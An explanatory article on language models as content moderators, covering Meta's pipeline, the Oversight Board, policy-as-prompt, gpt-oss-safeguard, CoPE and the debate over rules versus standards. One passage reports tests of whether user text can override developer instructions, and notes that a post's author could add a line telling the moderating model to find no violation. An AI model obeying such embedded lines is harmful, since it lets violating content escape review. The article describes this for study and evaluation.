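# Language models as content moderators: applying written policies and past decisions

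## How platforms decide what stays up

Content moderation means deciding which posts an online platform keeps up, restricts or removes. Each large platform publishes rules for its users. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, calls its rules the Community Standards. Until recently, paid reviewers and fairly simple automated systems did nearly all of this work. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can instead take the written rules and a post as input and produce a verdict with reasons. In 2026 Meta began handing much of its review work to such systems.

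The volume of content explains much of how moderation works. Facebook and Instagram users produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content in a single quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Human moderators can look at only a tiny fraction of it, so software has to choose which posts they see, and it decides many cases without human review.

### The path of a post

Meta's written policy restricts nudity but makes an exception for health information. An Instagram picture that shows the symptoms of breast cancer, with a few words of advice over it, should therefore stay up.

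Meta keeps banks of images and videos that reviewers have already found to break its rules. Software checks posts against these banks first and removes any copies, no matter who posts them. One mistaken entry can take down thousands or even millions of posts. The Oversight Board, the outside body that hears appeals against Meta's decisions, gives an example in its five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*. Reviewers had wrongly marked a cartoon about police violence in Colombia as a violation.

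If the picture matches nothing in the banks, it goes through classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples to sort posts into fixed categories. Here, each classifier scores how likely the post is to break a particular rule. Meta takes no action if the score is below one threshold, sends the post to a human reviewer if it is above that, and removes the post automatically if it is above a second, higher threshold. The Board has pressed Meta to explain publicly where it sets these thresholds, and Meta has only partly done so.

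In 2021 the Oversight Board found that Meta's automated systems were mistakenly removing breast cancer images because they missed the text overlaid on them. Meta responded with a new health classifier, and over 28 days in 2023 an additional 1,000 pieces of breast cancer content went to reviewers instead of being removed automatically.

A post can also reach a reviewer because another user reports it. The reviewer decides whether it breaks the written policy, using enforcement guidance that explains in more detail how to apply the policy and is often unpublished. The guidance does not always match the policy. In a 2025 case about symbols that hate groups use, the Board found that Meta's internal criteria for such symbols were much broader than its public explanation, so a user could have read the published rule carefully and still have broken the one reviewers were applying.

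Meta reserves certain exceptions to its rules for a smaller team with more context and wider powers than ordinary reviewers have. Passing a post up to that team is called escalation. One of these exceptions covers posts that show non-consensual sexual touching, without nudity, in order to raise awareness of abuse. The Oversight Board had asked for this exception after a case from India, and its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) records that the exception applies only on escalation. An ordinary reviewer may therefore recognize that a user meant to raise awareness but have no power to apply the exception.

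Reviewers also make plain mistakes. Three of them left up a video from Nigeria of men beaten for allegedly being gay, although it violated four Community Standards and exposed the men's identities in a country that criminalises same-sex relationships. To catch errors like this, platforms use golden sets, small collections of posts that policy experts have labelled with the answer they consider right. A company mixes these posts into a reviewer's queue, or runs a model on them, and counts how often the answers match the experts' labels.

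A user who disagrees with the result can appeal within Meta. In February 2024 alone, Meta received more than 7 million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its hate speech rules. Meta had recently started letting them add context that a classifier did not have when it scored the post, for instance that the post was satire or that it condemned the hatred it quoted, and 80% of them did so.

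Once a user has exhausted Meta's internal appeals, Meta issues a reference number for an appeal to the Oversight Board, as Meta's *Further asked questions* explains. Both the person who wrote a post and the person who reported it can appeal. Users in the European Union can also go to other outside bodies. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, and disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could examine the content. This figure suggests that many of the disputed decisions were wrong, but it is not an estimate of how often platforms err overall, because people mostly dispute decisions they think are wrong.

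### The Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, announced the Board in 2018, and the Board chose its first cases in October 2020. The Oversight Board's *Get to Know Our Board Members* gives biographies of its twenty members. Lawyers and legal academics are the largest group. The members include Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former prime minister of Denmark; Michael McConnell, a former US federal appeals judge; and Tawakkol Karman, a Yemeni journalist and Nobel laureate. Meta has had no part in choosing new members since April 2023. It funds the Board through a trust from which it cannot take the money back. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that Meta has extended this funding through 2028.

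In 2024, the latest year with an annual count, the Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. A committee of Board members selects the cases. Under the Board's *Overarching Criteria for Case Selection* (2024), it looks for cases that will set useful precedents, matter to public debate and affect many people, with a spread of regions and languages. Meta can also refer cases, but the Board's bylaws (2025) limit these referrals to content that is both "significant and difficult". The bylaws define a difficult case as one with strong arguments both for removing the post and for leaving it up.

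Not all of the Board's decisions are difficult. Of the 65 decisions in 2024, 32 were standard decisions with a full review, two were expedited, and 31 were summary decisions. The Board issues a summary decision when it asks Meta about a post and Meta concedes that its original decision was wrong. Anyone who tests a language model against the Board's record needs to separate these from the standard decisions, because a model could score well by getting mainly the easy cases right.

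Meta's Oversight Board assigns standard cases to a panel of five members, at least one from the region the post mainly affects. The panel receives a statement from the user, the history of the case and Meta's explanation of its decision. It can question Meta and consult outside linguists, academics or researchers who know the country. Every panellist must vote. If they cannot agree, the majority decides and the written decision includes the dissenting views. The whole Board then reviews the draft, and a majority of its members can send the case to a new panel. The Board aims to finish standard cases within 90 days of announcing them, while expedited cases have a limit of 30 days.

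All of this gives the panel far more information than an ordinary reviewer has, and more than a model has if it is given only the post and the policy. When such a model disagrees with the Board, it may have reasoned badly or lacked a fact that was in the case file.

The Oversight Board's charter (2023) directs the Board to ask whether Meta's decision fitted the company's content policies and stated values, with particular attention to human rights norms that protect free expression. It also tells the Board to treat its own earlier decisions as highly persuasive in similar cases. In practice, the human rights norms come from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty. Under Article 19, a restriction on speech must rest on a clear and public rule, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. The treaty binds governments,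 and the Board concedes that applying it to a company takes "a degree of interpretation and imagination".

Meta's Oversight Board considered a case from the 2022 protests in Iran involving the slogan "marg bar Khamenei". The slogan can mean "death to Khamenei", which taken literally is a threat against the country's supreme leader. In context, the Board read it as political rhetoric, closer to "down with Khamenei", and held that it did not violate Meta's rule against threats. Meta accepted the decision and began to allow the phrase in posts about the protests.

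The Oversight Board sometimes objects to the policy itself. Its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* records a 2026 ruling on a case about a Russian activist who tore up his passport at a press event. The Board upheld Meta's decision but also told Meta to make an exception to its privacy rules. A model given only the Community Standards could reach the right verdict in this case, but it would have no basis for proposing the exception.

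Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's decision on a particular post unless doing so could break the law. For identical posts in a parallel context, Meta promises only to examine whether applying the decision is technically and operationally feasible. The Board's recommendations are not binding, but Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days. The Board's policy advisory opinions, which give general guidance on a rule, are not binding either.

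In September 2026, the Oversight Board issued two rulings that included both binding orders and optional recommendations. *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) ordered Meta to remove a deepfake, a realistic AI-made video, of a local politician in Scotland. Meta had left the video on Facebook, but the Board found that it contained hate speech against refugees. The other ruling ordered the removal of a deepfake of a Muslim campaigner. Meta had to obey both orders but could decline the nine recommendations that came with them. Constantin (2026) reported the rulings and recommendations in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*.

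The share of recommendations Meta is said to follow varies with the source and with what counts as implementation. The Board's five-year review reports that Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. The annual report is more cautious. By August 2025, published information showed that Meta had fully implemented 60 recommendations and partially implemented another 47. Much of the remainder was still in progress, or was work Meta said it had done without publishing evidence.

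### Learning from labels and reading a policy

Engineers train the classifiers in this process on posts that people have already labeled, for example as "bullying" or "not bullying". A training program adjusts each classifier's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its scores match those labels as closely as possible. The policy's text is never an input to the classifier, so the policy affects it only through the labels. If the people labeling posts misread a rule or disagreed about it, the classifier also learns their errors and inconsistencies.

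Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions. The model takes text as input and produces text as output. Prompting means putting instructions and material in the input, and it does not change the model's parameters. For moderation, the prompt can contain the policy, the post and a request for a verdict with reasons, which researchers call policy-as-prompt.

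Changing a rule takes more work with a trained classifier than with a prompted language model. Meta used to remove posts that put the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", near the name of a person or organisation it had designated as dangerous. It presumed that every such post was praise, and the word led to more removals than any other. After the Board objected, Meta relaxed the rule in 2024 and now leaves such posts up unless they carry signals of violence or praise. A classifier trained on labels made under the old rule would keep applying that rule, so engineers would need to collect new labels and retrain it. With a prompted language model, they would edit the policy paragraph in the prompt, then test whether the model applies it correctly.

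Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, changes the model's parameters and can make a language model harder to distinguish from a classifier. A language model fine-tuned on thousands of past verdicts has learned from labels much as a classifier does, but engineers can still put the policy in its prompt. A reader who knows only that a system is a language model therefore knows little about how it moderates, and also needs to know whether the policy was part of its input when it produced the verdict.

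### Counting mistakes

Suppose 1,000 posts arrive, 50 of them break the rule against bullying, and a system removes 60. Of those removals, 40 are correct. The other 20 are false positives, permitted posts that the system took down. The ten bullying posts it missed are false negatives.

Precision is the share of removals that were correct, here 40 out of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of violating posts that the system caught, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. A stricter threshold for removal usually raises precision but lowers recall, because the system removes fewer acceptable posts but misses more bullying. Overall accuracy is a poor measure when violations are rare, because a system that removed nothing would still classify 950 of the 1,000 posts correctly.

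The choice of denominator matters just as much. Meta reports, as "enforcement precision", that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content users produced. The same calculation gives 2% (20 out of 1,000) for the system in the example above, although a third of its removals are wrong. Users produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content a quarter, so a rate just under 0.1% could still mean well over a hundred million wrongful removals.

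Each of these measures also relies on people's labels as the correct answers. Late in 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram, meaning its estimated share of all views, rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which led people to label the sample differently, so users may not have been posting more of this content.

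This hardly matters for spam or an obvious threat, where any competent reviewer will give the same answer, but it matters a great deal for a slogan like the Iranian one, where experts who know the policy and the facts can still disagree. A model could do very well on an ordinary stream of posts and badly on these harder cases, and its average score would barely change. So we should ask whether a model given the policy and the past decisions decides as an expert would, especially where the answer is not obvious, and not just whether it is accurate overall.

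## Giving a model the written policy

At Spotify, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, gave policy-as-prompt its name. An invented example shows how it works.

### From policy to verdict

A site for local classified ads might have a two-sentence policy on animals: "Users may not sell live animals. Users may offer an animal for rehoming without payment." A user might then post a photo with the text "Three kittens, nine weeks old, need loving homes. £60 each to cover vaccinations."

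The engineer's prompt joins three pieces of text, which *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) labels instruction, policy and content. The instruction tells the model what to decide and how to format the answer. The policy is the two sentences about animals. The content is the post, along with any context the site includes, such as the account's age or other ads. If the user has advertised four litters this year but the engineer leaves that out of the prompt, it cannot affect the verdict.

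The instruction asks a question with a fixed set of answers, here "yes" for a violation and "no" otherwise. A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The site can therefore use the probability of "yes", written P(yes | instruction, policy, content), as a score and set thresholds on it, as Meta does with classifier scores. The instruction can also ask for reasons, in which case the model might output "yes", the number of the rule, and a sentence such as "The post asks for £60 per kitten, and the policy allows rehoming only without payment." That sentence may not describe what produced the verdict.

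The word "payment" makes this case difficult. The £60 is literally a payment, since the new owner hands over money and gets a kitten. But someone who wrote the rule to stop people breeding animals for profit might not count a fee that only covers the vet's bill. A human reviewer who was unsure could ask a supervisor or check the enforcement guidance. A model given only the two sentences will still return an answer, and will interpret "payment" using whatever it learned in training about selling and rehoming pets.

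Suppose the site changes the second sentence to "Users may offer an animal for rehoming if they charge no more than its veterinary costs." The same post now complies if the model takes the user's word about the vaccinations. The edit makes clear what counts as payment, but the verdict depends on what the vet charged, which the post does not prove. If the site instead writes "without payment of any kind, including fees to recover costs", the post breaks the rule whatever the vet charged.

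### What an edit costs

With a classifier, the same edit would require new labels and retraining, as Meta's "shaheed" rule did. A traditional safety classifier needs thousands of labelled examples, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), so the ads site would have to find many animal ads and pay people to relabel the ones that mention a fee.

With policy-as-prompt, most of the work of changing a policy is checking the edit. The site should rerun its golden set and look for verdicts that should not have changed, such as one on a £900 puppy "to cover vet bills". *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) points out that how quickly a change can really be made depends on how long people take to write, evaluate and trial the new prompt.

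A classifier takes less computation to run than a language model, which has to process the policy as well as the post. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested an open model, Gemma 4, on posts from the social network Bluesky. It processed about 61 posts a minute with short descriptions of each label in the prompt, and about 49 with the full policy.

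### OpenAI's 2023 procedure

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) was an early published procedure for working this way. Policy experts first write a policy and label a small set of posts according to it, as a reference. GPT-4 then labels the same posts using the policy text, without access to the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts prompt GPT-4 to explain its labels, look for ambiguity in the policy and rewrite it. They repeat the labelling and rewriting until they are satisfied.

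On the ads site, the experts might have marked the kitten post as allowed while GPT-4 marked it as a violation, citing the £60. The experts would then notice that they had never defined "payment" and add the sentence about veterinary costs.

OpenAI said that this cut the cycle of policy changes from months to hours. It also warned that the model's judgments could carry biases from training and that people needed to keep checking them. Another problem is that a disagreement between the expert and GPT-4 doesn't by itself show what went wrong. The policy may be ambiguous, the expert may have made a mistake, or GPT-4 may have misread a clear sentence. Experts who keep revising a policy against the same few posts also need to test the final wording on new posts, to find out whether it works on those too.

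GPT-4 was too expensive to run on every post, so OpenAI suggested an optional last step of fine-tuning a much smaller model on GPT-4's labels. The smaller model is cheaper to run but less flexible, because if it learns only from labels, it needs a new set from GPT-4 whenever the policy changes.

### The case for policy-driven classification

A few months later, Dave Willner, who had led trust and safety at OpenAI, and Samidh Chakrabarti, who had led the civic integrity team at Facebook, made the general case for this approach in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (2024). They argued that the core of moderation is sorting content under written rules, and that language models can now do that directly. Large teams of reviewers are hard to set up and slow to redirect when a rule changes, and the reviewers suffer psychologically from the work. A model should be easier to check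 and more consistent as volume grows.

In early 2024, they called the method "quite brittle" because models lost track of long instructions, and they thought general-purpose models were too slow and too expensive for live moderation. They wanted a new kind of model that specialised in interpreting policies, and later built one, CoPE, at a company called Zentropi.

The technical report on that model, *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), also argues that large platforms mostly forbid frontline reviewers to use discretion, and write black-and-white rules so that thousands of people will decide alike. If that is right, a model that sticks to the text gives up little discretion that those reviewers had. With such a model, changing the rules means rewriting the text, which many more people can do than can train a classifier. Small communities could also enforce their own rules instead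 of borrowing a large platform's.

Neumann and colleagues object that moderation has never been only the application of rules. Moderators also discuss edge cases, and in communities that govern themselves, volunteers learn and revise the norms through these discussions. If a model applies the rules, the community may lose the people who knew how to use them. Meta's practice partly supports this view. Some of its exceptions apply only on escalation, so the text that frontline reviewers apply was never its whole policy.

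### Models trained to follow a supplied policy

Putting a policy in the prompt does not guarantee that a model will use it. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard, which Meta had fine-tuned to detect a fixed list of harms, on 1,000 random Bluesky posts. They scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For comparison, the bullying filter described earlier, with precision of 67% and recall of 80%, has an F1 of 0.73. Llama Guard scored 0.14 with its own list of harms and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. The general model that Meta had fine-tuned to make Llama Guard scored 0.44 with the same policy. Only 27 of the 1,000 posts broke the rules, so these scores are rough, but Llama Guard also trailed the general model on the test sets with many more violations.

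In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which follows whatever policy a developer supplies. Anyone can download the two versions, which have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Both write out their reasoning before giving a label. They follow the approach of Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained that tool by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for labelling posts under policies in line with the correct judgments of human experts.

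In *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), its technical report on the two safeguard models, OpenAI describes a test that put several policies in the prompt at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the golden set on all of them. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, against 43.2% for the general model GPT-5 Thinking and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. Accuracy on each policy could be much higher than these scores, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right only 47% of the time. The open model from which OpenAI made the larger version scored 32.5%, so the extra training helped.

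OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than its safeguard models. The safeguard models are also slow, so OpenAI advises developers to pick out relevant posts with small classifiers first. The safeguard models' written reasoning sometimes includes rules that are not in the policy.

The report also covers OpenAI's tests of whether a user's message could override the developer's instructions. The larger safeguard model passed 73% of these tests and the smaller one 51%, both worse than the models they came from. This result deserves more attention from moderators because a post is also text from a user, and its author could add a line telling the model to find no violation. OpenAI considers the result less important because it does not intend the models for chatting with users.

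A model may also ignore the policy and answer from a general sense of what looks hateful or obscene. To prevent this, Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE on identical posts under policies that contradict each other. For the ads site, the training data would include the kitten post twice, labeled 1 under a ban on all fees and 0 under the rule allowing veterinary costs. A model that ignored the policy could not label both correctly.

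This only works if each policy gives a clear answer. To find unclear wording, the team had a language model rephrase each policy without changing its meaning, then used a GPT-4-based tool to label posts under both versions. People reviewed the posts whose labels differed and revised the policy until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. The team then wrote stricter, looser and slightly altered versions of each policy.

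The first model, CoPE-A-9B, has 9 billion parameters and outputs only a 1 or a 0. On posts and policy versions held back from training, it scored an F1 of 0.91 for hate speech, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o. Its weakest topic was harassment, where it scored 0.73. The held-back policies covered the same seven topics as the training policies, so these scores are weak evidence of how well it would handle a new topic, such as pet sales.

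The team worked only in English and ran no systematic fairness audit. They also avoided rules that depend on an author's intentions or the truth of a claim. A ban on all fees would suit CoPE, but a rule that allows fees for veterinary costs might not, because applying it requires deciding whether the £60 really goes to the vet.

The May 2026 model card for Zentropi's second-generation model, *CoPE-B-A4B*, gives an average F1 of 0.81 across the seven topics, compared with 0.78 for GPT-5.4 and 0.75 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. On sexual content, the new model scored 0.81, down from 0.95 for the old one. Zentropi discourages using the new model without human review where the stakes are high.

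Zentropi ran that comparison on its own data. ROOST, an organisation that supports open-source safety tools, says that developers lack reliable benchmarks for models that accept any policy. In one outside comparison, *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tested a compressed version of CoPE-A-9B on four public hate-speech datasets, each with its own definition of hate speech. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol beat it on all four, though by less than a point on one.

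### Writing for a machine

In their essay, Willner and Chakrabarti recommend writing policies with headings and bold type, a definition for every important term, and narrow categories instead of broad ones. They also say exclusions should usually come before inclusions, because models tend to work through a policy in order and stop at the first category that fits. The ads site would therefore define "payment" and put the rehoming exception before the ban on sales.

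OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) similarly recommends examples close to the line between allowed and forbidden, and warns against words such as "generally" and "usually". Early testing suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens (very roughly 300 to 450 words) work best. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,298 in Meta's. To follow OpenAI's advice, Meta would have to divide its policy by topic and shorten the parts, and whoever shortened them would decide which exceptions to drop.

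When Majumdar and colleagues gave models only short label descriptions, the models flagged far too many posts. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

Palla and colleagues tested the effect of wording directly. They gave GPT-4o-mini several versions of a policy and 2,115 playlist requests that moderators had helped label. A version with bullet points and sections did best, and a wordy version did worst. Yet adding new facts and examples to the policy improved accuracy on average, so padding seems to do the harm. Switching between plain text and formats such as XML or JSON also changed the results.

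Their most awkward finding is that two versions with nearly equal accuracy gave different verdicts on some of the same requests. One had altered punctuation and the other had tighter phrasing, and their accuracies were 78.90% and 78.97%. A site that compared only the averages would think the choice between them did not matter, but it might decide whether the kitten ad stayed up.

Small models' results can change much more. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports a test that swapped the letters standing for "flag" and "do not flag". On one benchmark, Gemma-2-9B wrongly flagged 26% of acceptable items and missed 6% of violations before the swap, and wrongly flagged 4% and missed 46% after it. *Case as Judge* (2026) treats this kind of sensitivity as a reason to keep the policy out of the prompt and decide by comparing items with stored cases.

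Platforms can at least measure the problem by running several equivalent wordings of the prompt, and they can send posts to a person when the verdicts differ. Palla and colleagues also propose a "prompt genealogy", a log of every change to a prompt and the reason for it. Without this log, it is hard to tell whether a bad decision came from the policy, the phrasing or the model.

They also worry more broadly that platforms will start to prefer policies that models handle well. "Rehoming fees must be reasonable" is a sensible rule for people, but a model would tend to apply it inconsistently, so a site might replace it with "no more than £60". That would be easier to enforce but unfair to someone whose vet charged £75.

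### Splitting a policy into questions

Another way to handle a long policy is to turn it into yes/no questions and combine the answers by a fixed rule. For the version of the kitten policy that allows veterinary costs, the site could ask:

1. Does the post offer a live animal?
2. Does the user ask for money?
3. Is the money more than the animal's veterinary costs?

The post breaks the policy only if all three answers are yes. Having separate answers makes a disputed verdict easier to examine, since everyone here would agree on the first two and could focus on the third.

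Splitting a definition into parts does not reliably improve the verdicts. Paschalides and colleagues split the hate speech definitions of four datasets. In three of them, a text counted as hateful only if it both targeted people for a relevant identity and abused them. Splitting significantly improved results in 20% of their comparisons and worsened them in about 37%. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful texts, for the whole definition and the split one. Jev is a commercial model built to choose among fixed answers.

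| Model | Dynamic | MHS | HateXplain | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE-A-9B | 0.826 / 0.824 | 0.676 / 0.667 | 0.641 / 0.637 | 0.936 / 0.940 |
| Jev | 0.826 / 0.843 | 0.691 / 0.682 | 0.738 / 0.729 | 0.960 / 0.957 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.858 / 0.851 | 0.691 / 0.627 | 0.677 / 0.622 | 0.974 / 0.950 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.897 / 0.895 | 0.682 / 0.683 | 0.776 / 0.720 | 0.976 / 0.978 |

One likely reason is that errors add up. If a model answers each of three questions correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only 86% of the time.

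The same study also casts doubt on whether supplying a dataset's definition helps at all. Doing so changed up to 28% of a model's verdicts, but it significantly improved agreement with the human labels in only 29% of comparisons and reduced it in just as many. The models may have misapplied the definitions, or the people who labelled the data may not have followed them closely, in which case a model that did would agree less with their labels.

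Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, keep the official policy unchanged and add a second document, a "Decision Playbook". To write it, one model applies the policy to 240 to 480 labelled examples, and another drafts extra rules from its mistakes. Within each section of the policy, exceptions come before violations, and every rule includes the conditions under which it does not apply. The system tracks which errors each rule fixes and which correct verdicts it reverses, then revises or drops the harmful ones. On two hate-speech datasets and one of unfair contract terms, the playbooks raised macro-F1 by 4.2 to 11.1 points.

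So labelled examples are still useful when the model is given the policy, though hundreds may be enough where a classifier needs thousands. The playbook is in effect a new kind of enforcement guidance. On the ads site, it might contain an unpublished rule that vaccination fees are acceptable unless the user regularly advertises litters.

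## How much discretion a written rule leaves

The ads site's policy left a question about vaccination fees to whoever applied it, and the unpublished playbook rule settles that question in advance. Legal theorists treat this as a choice between rules and standards, which they often explain with speed limits. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles an hour" is a rule, because it fixes in advance which fact decides the case. "Do not drive at an unreasonable speed" is a standard. It names a criterion, but the police officer applying it has to weigh the rain, the traffic and the state of the road.

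*Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) reviews legal scholarship on the difference between rules and standards. Rules are more predictable: a driver who knows that the limit is 50 can tell what the police will punish, but can also exploit the rule by doing 49 in fog. A standard may deter that driver, but it leaves careful drivers unsure what the police will punish.

Rules and standards are also fair in different ways. A rule treats everyone alike, so it punishes someone who does 55 on an empty road to get an injured child to hospital, and spares someone who does 45 on ice. A standard can give the right result in both cases, but it also lets an officer favor people he likes.

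The choice between a rule and a standard also determines who makes the important decisions. Whoever writes a rule, such as a speed limit, makes them beforehand, and the police officer only reads the speed gun. A standard, such as "drive at a safe speed", leaves them to the officer and the courts. Rules generally take more work to write than standards but less to apply, which matters to a company with billions of posts to judge. Most laws and policies mix the two.

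### Rules on paper, standards in practice

Keydar and colleagues apply this distinction to Meta's hate speech policy, which Meta now calls its policy on hateful conduct. Their argument has three steps:

1. Meta has made the policy more rule-like since 2011.
2. Language models that enforce such a policy weigh context, much as people do when they apply a standard.
3. The policy as enforced therefore departs from the policy as written.

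If they are right, a user who studies the published rules still cannot predict what Meta will remove, and Meta's policy writers have lost power to a model whose decisions nobody can inspect.

The policy grew from about 50 words in 2011 to about 300 in May 2018 and 1,600 by the end of 2024. Meta cut it to roughly 1,300 when it loosened its rules in January 2025. Under the 2011 version, users could not "single out individuals" by race, religion and similar traits. The current text defines its main terms, lists forbidden comparisons (insects, bacteria, particular animals for particular groups) and makes exceptions, including one for people who curse at a gender after a romantic break-up.

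Enforcement software moved the other way, from strict rules toward discretion. The earliest systems worked from lists of banned words, which left no room for judgment. Such a filter removes a slur even when a member of the targeted group uses it affectionately, and misses the same slur with one letter changed. A language model can respond to signs that the writer is quoting or joking, and can catch a coded phrase that is on no list.

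Keydar and colleagues describe language models as applying "rules by the millions". During training, a model picks up an enormous number of patterns in how people use words, and each pattern works like a tiny rule. When the model judges a post, it combines many of these patterns, giving them different weights. The calculation is mechanical, like applying a rule, but the verdict shifts with context and is hard to predict, as with a standard. Casey and Niblett had hoped that AI would turn a lawmaker's aims into a precise command for each situation. Keydar and colleagues reply that nobody intended or approved the tiny rules inside a language model, and compare those rules to a "shadow legislator".

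The phrase fairly describes how such models work, but it doesn't distinguish them from people. Keydar and colleagues concede in a footnote that human judgment may also rely on a great many unspoken rules of thumb. Their case therefore depends on the scale and opacity of the models, and on whether the models' verdicts depart from the text.

### How rule-like the policy is

The length of a policy is only a rough guide to how much discretion it leaves. Meta's policy is a long list of rules, but it also contains standards that require judgment. It allows people to use a slur about themselves or in an empowering way "where the speaker's intention is clear", and Meta "may" remove the post if the intention is unclear. Similarly, the provision on attacks against beliefs or institutions depends on whether the post is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm.

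Some of the growth also came from publishing guidelines that reviewers already had. In April 2018, Meta added its internal enforcement guidelines to the Community Standards. Its head of policy had said of an earlier expansion, in 2015, "We're not changing anything about the policies." The published text has clearly become more rule-like, but reviewers' instructions may have changed much less.

### Supplying the full policy

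The evidence for the second step is weaker. Keydar and colleagues take one illustration from an online tutorial, whose prompt tells a model to look for hate speech without defining it. A model given an undefined term has to supply the meaning itself, as an officer does with "unreasonable".

Keydar and colleagues also ran a small experiment on Google's Gemini, with a one-sentence definition of hate speech in the prompt. Gemini classed as hate speech a statement that Jews own nearly every major American TV channel. It reversed that verdict when the sentence began "According to NYT", but not when it began "According to Steve Bannon". They see this as something close to judicial discretion.

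Meta's policy makes an exception for people who share someone else's words to report on or condemn them. A model given that text might also treat the newspaper version differently, and it would then be applying a written exception. The experiment didn't test this, because Gemini wasn't given the policy.

Keydar and colleagues add that the model stays stable when irrelevant details change, but three sentences are too few to establish that. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, found that hate speech verdicts can flip when the text signals that the speaker has a different linguistic identity, though larger models were more robust. A speaker's identity is sometimes relevant, as with reclaimed slurs, but a model that reacts to dialect in general is not weighing context as a careful judge would.

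Majumdar and colleagues ran a better test, in which they gave models Bluesky's full policy, divided into 177 rules. Bluesky does not publish its moderators' instructions, so the enforcement details came from the company whose software automates some of Bluesky's labels. Two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, mostly chose the same label. Their agreement was lowest on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, at 0.78 on a scale that corrects for chance and on which 1 is perfect agreement.

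Majumdar and colleagues then asked the models which rules they had relied on. The two models cited similar rules when they reached the same verdict (a rank correlation of 0.82) and less similar ones when they disagreed (0.58). Many of these disagreements were over rude posts. Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and flag the post, while Qwen tended to cite an exception and leave it up. Both models had the whole text, which did not settle which provision took precedence. About 40% of the rules were never cited by either model.

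When researchers varied how much of the policy the prompt contained, between 95% and 96% of verdicts stayed the same. This fits with the earlier finding that detailed rules roughly halved the number of flagged posts, because most posts are harmless under any wording. The policy text seems to matter mainly for a small share of posts, and the model still has discretion in judging those.

In some cases, neither the text nor the context helps much. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model systems, four of them built for moderation, on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. No system reliably agreed with them, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed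 the models' stated reasons more than their verdicts. The general-purpose models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are now old, so newer ones may do better.

This result is evidence against the idea that language models weigh context well, but it doesn't show that they follow the written policy. A model that flags a reclaimed slur despite an exception for it also departs from the text, by applying the rule too rigidly.

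Models can also be more rigid than the people they might replace. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal from an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o but sympathy did not, although it had swayed the judges. In the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner describes strict adherence to legal rules as "formalist". Deciding a court case is very different from moderating posts, but the result makes it hard to say that language models are inherently more like standards than rules.

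Keydar and colleagues consider solving this by fine-tuning a model until it follows the rules closely, but they think that doing so too literally would destroy the sensitivity to context that made the model worth using. Zentropi's CoPE may be a middle course, since its developers trained it to change its verdict when the policy changes. But they also avoided rules about an author's intentions, and Meta's slur exception is such a rule.

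### How much discretion reviewers had

The argument also assumes that something was lost when models took over from people. Chakrabarti and colleagues partly support this assumption by describing frontline reviewers who are not allowed to use discretion and must escalate unusual posts. But reviewers still need discretion to apply a policy that depends on whether a speaker's intention is clear, because they have to decide what counts as clear.

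People who apply the same text carefully still disagree. Two of the researchers on Majumdar's team independently labelled all 4,000 posts in their test set under Bluesky's policy. Their agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Their disagreements show that human readers don't simply extract the answer from the text. The 0.81 isn't directly comparable with the models' 0.78, which comes from a different measure and a harder set of posts.

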